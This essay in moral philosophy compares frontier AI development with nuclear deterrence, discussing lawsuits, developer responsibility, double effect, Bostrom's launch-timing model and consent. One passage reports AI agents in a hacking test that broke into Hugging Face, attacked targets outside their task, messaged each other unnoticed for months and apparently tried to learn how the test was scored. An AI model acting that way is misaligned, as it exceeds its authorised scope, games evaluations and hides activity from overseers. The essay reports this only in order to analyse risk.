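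On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a claim that can cover a danger as well as an injury. For instance, a court might order someone to move a store of dynamite away from houses before it explodes.

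Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies' own statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These quotations are better evidence that the companies knew of the danger than that the danger is so large, since Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

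The nonprofits base their right to sue on a harm much smaller than extinction. California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The farmer could not bring the case, because she stands to lose her life but has lost no money. The full headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction.

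State governments have asked for less than a complete halt. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions another lawsuit, which accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that lawsuit succeeded, the companies could find it harder to reduce the risk together.

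The nonprofits have one advantage over the Marshall Islands, because a company that does business in California must answer to that state's courts, while most nuclear states could decline the authority of the International Court of Justice. But California's courts have no power over a developer that works only in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

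## Comparing who creates the risk and what they intend

The Marshall Islands sued nine states over nuclear weapons, while the American nonprofits sued five companies over AI. The main argument for nuclear deterrence is that a government has a duty to protect its people. But a company has no general duty to protect the public, and nobody elected its managers to do so.

### Companies and public authority

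In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas held that only a ruler may declare a just war, because private people can take their grievances to a court. Public authority seems to matter for deterrence too. If a rich landowner in Kansas had built a nuclear missile in 1985 to deter the Soviet Union, people who accepted the Air Force's missiles in the next county would still have wanted the police to take his away, even if he guarded it better than the Air Force guarded its own.

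A government's power over such weapons is tolerable because the government is accountable in ways the landowner is not. Voters can remove a president. Only the president can order an American launch, and the order passes down a chain of command, so responsibility for it would be clear. This accountability protects the farmer in Brazil less because she cannot vote in the United States. But her government can negotiate with the American government and sign treaties that bind it, which it cannot do with OpenAI.

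Private people may still defend others in an emergency. A passer-by may tackle a gunman if no police officer is near, and a frontier developer could similarly say that it is protecting the public from a more careless rival. But the passer-by has to step back when the police arrive, so a developer that acts because governments have failed to act should want them to take over.

By this standard Anthropic does better than a company that opposes all regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit the speed of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf doubts that the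 industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

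The accord does not make the companies agents of the state, because they still decide what to train and when to release it. When a government hires a company to build warheads, the government decides how many to build, owns them and controls their use. The AI companies are more like a factory that stores explosives and has promised the mayor that it will inspect them. If the explosives go off, the mayor shares the blame for relying on that promise, but the factory was not working for the town.

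According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. A law debated and passed by Congress would give developers a better claim to act with Americans' authority, but it would give them none from the farmer. She is therefore about as badly off when a company creates the risk as when a foreign nuclear state does. Developers' private status mostly weakens the defence they can offer their fellow citizens.

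### Whether rivals excuse a developer

A developer may say that if it stopped, somebody worse would build the same thing. Some people who believe this also think that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, that nobody has an adequate plan for making it safe, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. They do not think new medicines or economic growth would justify the risk at present. They work for a frontier developer anyway, because they expect others to go ahead and think a relatively careful company can do useful safety research and warn governments.

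Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, came to the opposite conclusion. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice during the Second World War. He joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. For Rotblat, the threat of a German bomb justified the work only while it lasted, so he had to keep checking whether it still existed.

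Developers should do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, the danger from China gives American companies a weaker reason to hurry than Amodei suggests, although the companies would still have to worry about one another.

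Defenders of a careful AI developer sometimes compare it to a state that keeps its nuclear weapons while its rivals keep theirs. Many people who deplore these weapons would not want their own country to disarm alone. But a nuclear arsenal deters rivals from using theirs, while training a model does nothing to stop rivals from training their own and may add to the danger. If two developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1-0.9^2$, or 19 percent.

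The developer therefore has to show that its presence makes other companies safer. Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence does this, through what he calls a Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

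Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is leading others in a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers its safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the added influence doesn't justify speeding up the field.

Some algebra helps to separate these claims. Let $p$ be the chance that the company is first to build superintelligence and $s$ the chance of disaster if it is. Let $r$ be the chance of disaster if the company leaves the race, and $r'$ the chance if it stays but a rival gets there first. Staying reduces the total risk only if

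$$ps+(1-p)r' < r.$$

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes that things have an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology and 60 percent if somebody else does, so $s$ is 20 percent and $r$ is 40 percent. If Anthropic has a one in four chance of being first and does not affect its rivals, staying reduces the total risk from 40 to 35 percent.

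That advantage could easily disappear. If competition from Anthropic made its rivals hurry enough to raise $r'$ above about 47 percent, staying would make disaster more likely. Leaving could also have a benefit that Dearnaley's figures omit. If a company gave up a business worth billions because it feared killing everyone, governments might take the danger more seriously. If that brought $r$ below 35 percent, leaving would be better even if Anthropic had no bad effect on its rivals.

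The managers who make these estimates also have a reason to get them wrong. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about what Google would do with AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company can sincerely believe that it is the most careful, but at most one of them is right. If several companies join a race, each to protect the world from the others, they may leave the world in more danger than if none of them had accepted that reasoning.

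Nonconsequentialists may object even if the estimates are correct. It would be wrong to try to kill a man on the grounds that two other people are plotting to kill him and your method is more likely to fail than theirs. A surgeon seems different, since she may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient who would otherwise probably die, because the operation improves that patient's own chances of survival.

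A developer that really lowered the farmer's risk of death would be more like the surgeon. The farmer would have no ex ante complaint against the developer's decision to stay in the race. She could still complain about the race as a whole, since she would be safer if every company stopped. The surgeon can no longer appeal to the emergency once the patient wakes up. Likewise, a developer has a better excuse if it openly asks governments to halt the whole industry, itself included, and continues only because they refuse.

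Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch, so neither had to disarm alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's suggestion is sincere and thinks the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep developing AI at full speed.

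More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers have also used an open letter to ask the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. An agreement on AI would be harder to check than the missile treaty because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, inspectors can count missiles but not an AI system's capabilities.

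In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay that is relevant to how much freedom a developer has while the race continues. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. He called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said no incident had prompted it.

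Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and needed its computers for something else. But if the delay was genuine, Amodei evidently thought Anthropic could wait. In that case, rivals do not force a developer to take every step as soon as it can. At most, competition excuses the steps a developer needs to take to keep its influence, and the developer is responsible for any risk it adds beyond that.

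### Between making and using

A nuclear weapon usually harms people only after somebody decides to use it. Building one creates a danger, but a government can change its mind afterwards. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. An officer might also refuse an order to launch.

Making and using are less separate for AI than for nuclear weapons. A model stored on a disk does nothing, but its developer has to run it to train and test it. Many models now work as agents that choose their own steps towards a goal and can run programs or use websites. They can therefore do harm while the developer is still finding out what they can do.

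In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. It says some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

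The agents had been able to exchange messages for months during training. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* notes that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their agents took unexpected actions in the real world.

These agents were taking a hacking test, so their break-in is less surprising than if they had been doing somebody's accounts. They attacked the wrong target, but they had learned to attack from their developers' training. The break-in is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would try to kill people. It is much better evidence that AI can attack an outsider without any person deciding on the attack. Nobody received an order to attack that they could refuse, as an officer could with a nuclear launch, and the attack happened during a test of the kind developers rely on to find dangers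 before a release.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far short of extinction. But if he is right, a promise not to release dangerous models protects the farmer much less than a promise not to launch missiles, because the danger begins before the release.

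Some nuclear systems also reduce this difference. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", built to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They fear that an AI race would encourage states to automate more of these decisions. Someone who objects to machines that can kill without a human decision should therefore object to automatic retaliation systems as well as to uncontrollable AI.

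The Catholic Church has treated nuclear weapons and AI differently. Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, partly because of the risk of accidents. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, describes AI as a product of human creativity that people can use well or badly. It repeats Francis's call to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and takes seriously the worry that such technology could threaten humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV later devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. Neither document condemns the possession of AI as such.

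This difference makes sense because a hospital can use AI to read X-rays without endangering anybody, while a hydrogen bomb has hardly any harmless use. But Francis's point about accidents would apply to a particular AI system if merely keeping and testing it could cause a catastrophe. A Catholic could therefore welcome AI in hospitals and still hold that nobody should possess a system that might escape human control.

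### Neither a threat nor a plan to kill

Frontier developers do not plan to kill anyone, even conditionally, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle gives no reason to condemn them. Kenny charges that a deterrer has murder in his heart, but it would be absurd to say this of an engineer who hopes to cure cancer.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This is a conditional intention to do the right thing, unlike a deterrer's conditional intention to do something terrible. But Amodei might not recognise the condition in time. A radar operator knows roughly what an incoming missile looks like on a screen, whereas Anthropic would have to notice that its methods were failing, perhaps while its models still passed their tests, and then give up an enormous business.

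The hostage objection also fails against AI development. If everyone on Earth could move somewhere AI could not reach, a developer could still train the same model and sell it for the same purposes. The danger to people does not help the developer achieve anything, so people everywhere are bystanders to its work.

McMahan's argument from risk still applies to AI, but in a different form. In his example, a man with a violent temper buys a gun and so risks killing someone himself. A developer that might lose control of a model is more like a man who keeps a tiger in his garden. He risks his neighbours being killed by an animal he brought there, though he does not expect to murder them himself.

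One of McMahan's reasons therefore does not apply to AI. Many people think that becoming a killer is especially bad, and that a person should take more care to avoid committing murder than to prevent someone else from committing it. A developer that loses control of a model may be guilty of recklessness, but it does not thereby become a murderer. So anyone who objects to deterrence mainly because it could make us murderers has less reason to object to AI.

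In another respect the developer is in a worse position, because an AI system probably cannot share the blame for the harm it causes. If an American missile crew destroyed a city, the crew who obeyed would share the blame with the president who gave the order. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be impossible to hold anybody fairly responsible, because its makers and commanders could not control or predict what it did. That seems too generous to people who knew the weapon was unpredictable when they switched it on. A tiger's unpredictability is a reason not to keep one in a garden, so it does not excuse a keeper whose tiger hurts someone.

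Deliberate misuse of AI does involve a wrongful intention, but it is the user's, not the developer's. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus and killed people with it, the terrorist would be a murderer, while the developer would be like a chemist who sold poison without asking questions. A law can forbid selling poison so carelessly even if the chemist doesn't want anyone to die.

As with nuclear weapons, a constraint that protects the farmer has to cover the risk of harm whether or not anyone would inflict it deliberately. A constraint against only the risk of deliberate killing would leave out most of the danger AI poses to her.

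### Accidental war and the first atomic test

Loss of control over AI involves no threat, so accidental nuclear war is a closer parallel than retaliation. On 9 November 1979 a computer at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and the alarm was over within minutes.

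At Hugging Face, too, a test affected the real world. But in 1979 people had a chance to correct the mistake before anyone was harmed, whereas OpenAI learned of the attack only after it had happened. Better supervision could narrow this difference, and OpenAI and other developers have strong reason to work on it.

The parallel is still imperfect, because a false alarm is dangerous only if somebody is ready to retaliate. Even an accidental war would therefore depend on the threat of retaliation. A critic of deterrence can blame such a war partly on the decision to keep missiles aimed at another country, and no AI developer has made a decision quite like that.

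The first atomic test was not a threat against most of the people it seemed to endanger. Häggström calls it the one striking predecessor of the choice to risk everyone's lives for the sake of AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely. They exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

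The physicists intended to make a weapon, but burning the atmosphere would not have served their aims. Everyone outside the project was a bystander to that risk, and none of them could object because the project was secret. The farmer's grandparents in Brazil were in the same position as a family in Chicago.

Häggström points out that the physicists ended their written report on the problem by calling further work "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so nobody had ignored its advice by going ahead, but it suggests that some of the physicists thought they had not completely settled the matter. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released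 the model.

Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early research on the bomb, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. Other physicists, including Hans Bethe, thought the calculations had ruled it out altogether. A 1 percent chance of extinction from AI would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

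Compton's remark also bears on the argument from rivals. He was thinking of Nazi Germany, the worst rival most people can imagine, and he still thought that beating it could not justify a significant risk to everyone. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the test. A developer who accepts a risk of several percent to stay ahead of another company, or even of China, is far more willing to gamble than Compton was.

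Nuclear explosions turned out to be unable to ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists could calculate the danger but had no need to reduce it. By contrast, Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

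He is surely right that care can make AI safer, but this makes it harder to justify taking the risk today. If workers are still strengthening a bridge, you need a reason to cross before they finish, whereas you would gain nothing by waiting if you had finished your calculations and nothing could change whether the bridge would hold.

### What double effect requires

An AI developer might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, since extinction would be neither its goal nor a means to its goal. But the doctrine also requires the harm to be proportionate to the good, which is demanding when the harm is the death of everyone.

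Walzer adds a condition in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thinks that merely not wanting civilians to die is too easy a standard for soldiers to meet. They must also try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. His examples include the wartime attacks on the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's atomic research. The Allies at first sent commandos instead of bombers, to spare Norwegian civilians. Dozens of soldiers died in the first attempt, which failed. The second attempt wrecked the equipment without killing anyone.

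A developer that takes precautions mostly loses money and time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Anthropic has accepted some of this loss. It delayed training for six weeks and, as Lotz reports, promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models.

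These delays satisfy part of Walzer's condition, but six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. Amodei would probably answer that a longer delay by Anthropic alone would let less careful companies take the lead. That may be true, and Walzer does not require soldiers to take so many risks that they lose the war. Anthropic could still be obliged to do all it can to bring about an agreement under which everybody waits. Its support for laws to pace development is therefore part of what double effect requires.

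Under double effect, regretting a risk is also not enough to make it acceptable. If a pilot could destroy a factory just as effectively by waiting until Sunday, when the neighbourhood is empty, he may not bomb it on Monday just because he is in a hurry. If slower development would bring the same medicines with less danger, developers need to justify their current speed as well as their decision to build AI at all.

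### Threats between AI powers

Some proposals would bring threats back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence between states developing AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage every state from trying.

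The possible attacks range from spying and hidden interference with training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Such a policy would involve states, threats and conditional intentions, so the 1980s arguments about nuclear deterrence would apply to it much more directly than they do to a company that trains a model.

Nonconsequentialists would not all condemn a threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project. The Wrongful Intentions Principle forbids a conditional intention only if the threatened act would itself be wrong. If a project in another country put everyone at serious risk, it might be permissible to damage its computers, just as Norwegian commandos were entitled to damage Germany's heavy-water plant. If so, threatening to damage them would also be permissible. A threat to bomb a data centre in the middle of a city would be much harder to defend.

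The policy also doesn't need hostages, because it targets machinery. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centres far from cities so that people would be out of the way, and the threat would work just as well if nobody lived near them. This makes the policy closer to Dworkin's bounce-back device than to a threat against Moscow.

The danger to bystanders would remain. Rendall and colleagues note that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, though they doubt that either country would lightly attack the other over research that looks harmless. The danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Neither side could be sure how far ahead the other was, so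 one might attack by mistake.

Threats of sabotage could make the farmer safer or worse off, depending on how much they raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose they reduced the chance of extinction from AI from 3 to 2 percent but raised the chance of a global nuclear war by 2 percentage points. If 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people would starve to death in the war, the threats would add 1.25 percentage points to the average person's risk of death and remove only 1. The farmer would be worse off, and she would again be a bystander to a nuclear threat. If the threats raised the chance of war by only 1 point, the average person would be safer with them.

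## Comparing who benefits and who bears the risk

Defenders of nuclear deterrence say it prevents harm, chiefly to the people of the state that practises it. Frontier AI developers mostly promise gains, such as cures and wealth, which could reach a farmer in Brazil as well as their own customers. If she might share in those gains, AI is easier to justify to her than deterrence. But providing a gain usually justifies less danger than preventing a harm does, which counts against AI.

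### Gambles within one life

Suppose an operation has a 1 percent chance of killing you and will otherwise end your back pain. You might reasonably accept it. If the operation would end a stranger's back pain instead, while you still ran the risk of dying, the odds would be the same, but you would gain nothing. Many nonconsequentialists think a gain can make up for a loss much more easily when both fall to the same person. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously.

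Deterrence largely protects some people by putting others at risk. It makes Americans safer partly by endangering the farmer, who gets at most a share of the general peace. With AI, the farmer could bear the risk and also stand to benefit substantially herself, since it might kill her but might also cure her of a disease.

Nobody would profit from the farmer's death either, since extinction would kill a developer's owners too. The gamble can still be unfair, because a shareholder may gain far more than the farmer if it succeeds, while both face the same risk.

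### Harms prevented and benefits conferred

In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), Seana Shiffrin argues that preventing a greater harm can justify injuring someone without their consent, but that providing a pure benefit, meaning a good that does not also remove or prevent a harm, generally cannot. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save his life, but not to give him a better memory, even if he would gladly have accepted the trade. Shiffrin also imagines a rich man who drops gold from a plane onto an island whose people he cannot contact, and a piece of it breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor is still accountable for the injury.

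On this view, nobody may risk the farmer's life to make her rich. Curing her cancer is different because it would prevent a harm. Slowing her ageing is less clear. If death at 85 is a harm, postponing it prevents one, but if 85 years make a complete life, a few more centuries would be more of an added benefit, like the better memory.

### Bostrom's argument from surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts ageing as a harm. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

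Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 percent, as it is for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

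$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait, given that safety research lowers the risk but some people die in the meantime. Let $h$ be the yearly death rate now, $m$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. In his simplest model of timing, people gain the most expected years if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

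$$\frac{h-m}{h+r}.$$

He sets $h$ at one in 40, or 2.5 percent. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year ($r \approx 0.105$), the formula gives a launch threshold of about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, launch should therefore wait 9.4 years. If it starts at 5 percent, launch should happen at once.

His later models add more realistic preferences. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining years doubled or they died on the spot, and allowing for this caution makes the best delay longer. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready for release, because researchers can then study the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point, then pause for some months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not offer this as a policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could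 drive the work underground or into the military.

His death rate overstates the loss of life from short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. That is less than a third of his 2.5 percent, which comes from treating a person with 40 years left as equally likely to die in any year. Most such people are very likely to survive the next year. Under the formula, a death rate of 0.8 percent means waiting until the risk is about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. The error matters less for delays of several decades, because people alive today would grow old in that time.

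In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people do not want what Bostrom's models maximise. He thinks people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom the analysis leaves out.

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told another critic that he does not endorse considering only existing people, but thinks this view may be part of a more plausible one. His answer is a fair defence of working out what the view implies. It also means that it would be wrong to quote 97 percent as a risk he thinks acceptable.

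A deontologist will have a further objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that $x$ could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By his first calculation, killing a random 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everybody would call that mass murder, although each person's prospects would be the same as in a 97 percent gamble on extinction. In the gamble, at least, no survivors would gain from other people's deaths, but whoever took it on others' behalf would still be risking their lives without permission.

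### Why an average gain is not enough

People have different amounts of life to lose. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise adds $g$ years to each life. Someone with $L$ years left gains expected years only if

$$0.9(L+g) > L, \quad \text{or} \quad g > \frac{L}{9}.$$

| Years left without AI | Extra years needed to break even | Expected gain or loss if AI adds 5 years |
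|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 4.4 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 | +3.7 |

If AI adds five years to each life, these three people gain 0.9 years on average, but the youngest loses 1.5 years. An average gain does not answer the complaint of someone who loses, just as a doctor could not justify giving every patient on a ward the same risky drug on the grounds that most of them needed it.

If AI added more than a thousand years, all three would gain from a 10 percent gamble, but they would still disagree about when to take it. An 80-year-old American has about a 5 percent chance of dying within a year. If $h$ is 5 percent and research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes AI will give everyone, so for her $h$ equals $m$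 and the formula gives a risk threshold of zero. She does best to wait as long as the risk is falling, at least until she starts to age.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours speed. This argument has some force for anyone who cares about individual complaints. If the farmer is 75, with a failing heart and no good hospital nearby, she has a reason to object to delay, even though her granddaughter has a reason to object to a hasty launch.

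If developers wait and the farmer dies of heart disease, they have failed to save her, but if they hurry and AI kills the granddaughter, their own product has killed her. Most nonconsequentialists think people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved, so when the losses are similar, the granddaughter's complaint should count for more.

### What Aaronson would pay for

Aaronson's Faust parameter, the chance of extinction he would accept, depends on what he hopes to gain. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), he named "curiosity and wonder" as a central part of why he wanted systems like GPT to exist. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he said he might accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

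The answers to great questions are close to a pure benefit, so on Shiffrin's view they could not justify risking the farmer's life, even if the farmer would like to know how the universe began.

Aaronson also gave a 2 percent chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, but this was a prediction, not a limit on the risk he would accept. He explained in *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023 that he had taken the geometric mean of two estimates, about 50 percent, which his most worried friends might think sane, and about 0.1 percent, which his other friends might think sane. That gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.022$. He was partly joking, and he thought a catastrophe in which AI played a lesser part was much more likely.

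Aaronson does not seem to have changed the Faust parameter since. The December post does not revise it. In February 2026, he announced a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but gave no new figure (Aaronson, 2026).

Häggström warns that developers could use such an allowance again with each new model. This is especially a problem for Aaronson's version, because people can learn the answers to the great questions only once. If one model had already answered them, every later model would need some other justification.

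### Who would receive the gains

Extinction would kill everyone, but the gains from AI might not reach everyone. Effective drug combinations against HIV appeared in 1996. Brazil began providing them free that year, while South Africa's public hospitals did not do so widely until 2004. A treatment for ageing could spread just as unevenly, and its owner might charge a high price.

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading countries might benefit more, but leaves the question aside. His arithmetic can take it in. Suppose the farmer has 40 years left, AI brings a 10 percent risk of extinction, and she has a chance $a$ of receiving a treatment that would add 20 years to her life. She gains on average only if

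$$0.9(40+20a) > 40,$$

which requires $a$ to be more than 22 percent. If the treatment would instead let her live for 1,400 years, a chance of 1 in 300 would be enough. That is a reason to distrust the calculation more than a reason for her to be satisfied, because very few people would accept a 10 percent risk of death for one ticket in a lottery with 300 tickets, however good the prize.

A developer that defends AI as a gamble within her life therefore has to make her likely to receive the treatment. It could bind itself now to supply medicines at cost, or to give poorer countries a share of its profits. Otherwise, much of the gamble trades her life against the lives of richer people.

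### Whether slower development would be safer

Even if the gains did reach the farmer, a developer would still have to justify its speed, because a slower pace might bring the same gains with less danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company moving from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. A slower company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then returns to developing stronger AI. Because computing power quadruples each year in the model, a company that starts development a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to continue the safety research.

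In this scenario the risk falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet both a monthly limit on danger and a one-year limit on delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

Gan takes the 75 percent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Losing control of AI also might not kill everyone. But if these figures are even roughly right, the customers' complaint about waiting for better software is trivial compared with the farmer's complaint about the danger.

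People who would die during the delay have a much more serious complaint. If AI could save everyone from the day of its launch, 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, would die because of a year's delay. Even if only half of the disasters in Gan's scenario ended in extinction, the delay would reduce each person's risk of death by more than 30 percentage points. The comparison is closer if the danger is small to begin with. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent and a year's research would halve it, waiting would reduce each person's risk of dying from extinction by 0.5 percentage points but add 0.8 points of risk from other causes. But AI would not save everyone immediately, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world, as Bostrom notes.

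A delay also does less good if rivals carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice facing two competing states and finds that a purely self-interested state's best response is to pause once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Leaders who think the risk is below that level would still want to race, and they might be wrong about the risk.

### Whether a good bet can replace consent

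Emergency surgery on an unconscious patient is permissible without consent, but Shiffrin's argument counts against extending that exception to pure benefits, even though some people would compare a sufficiently good gamble on AI to such surgery. People agree much more about which harms they want to avoid than about which extra goods are worth risking their lives for. For example, one person might risk a great deal to live for centuries, while another wants to see her children grow up and has no interest in living to 1,000.

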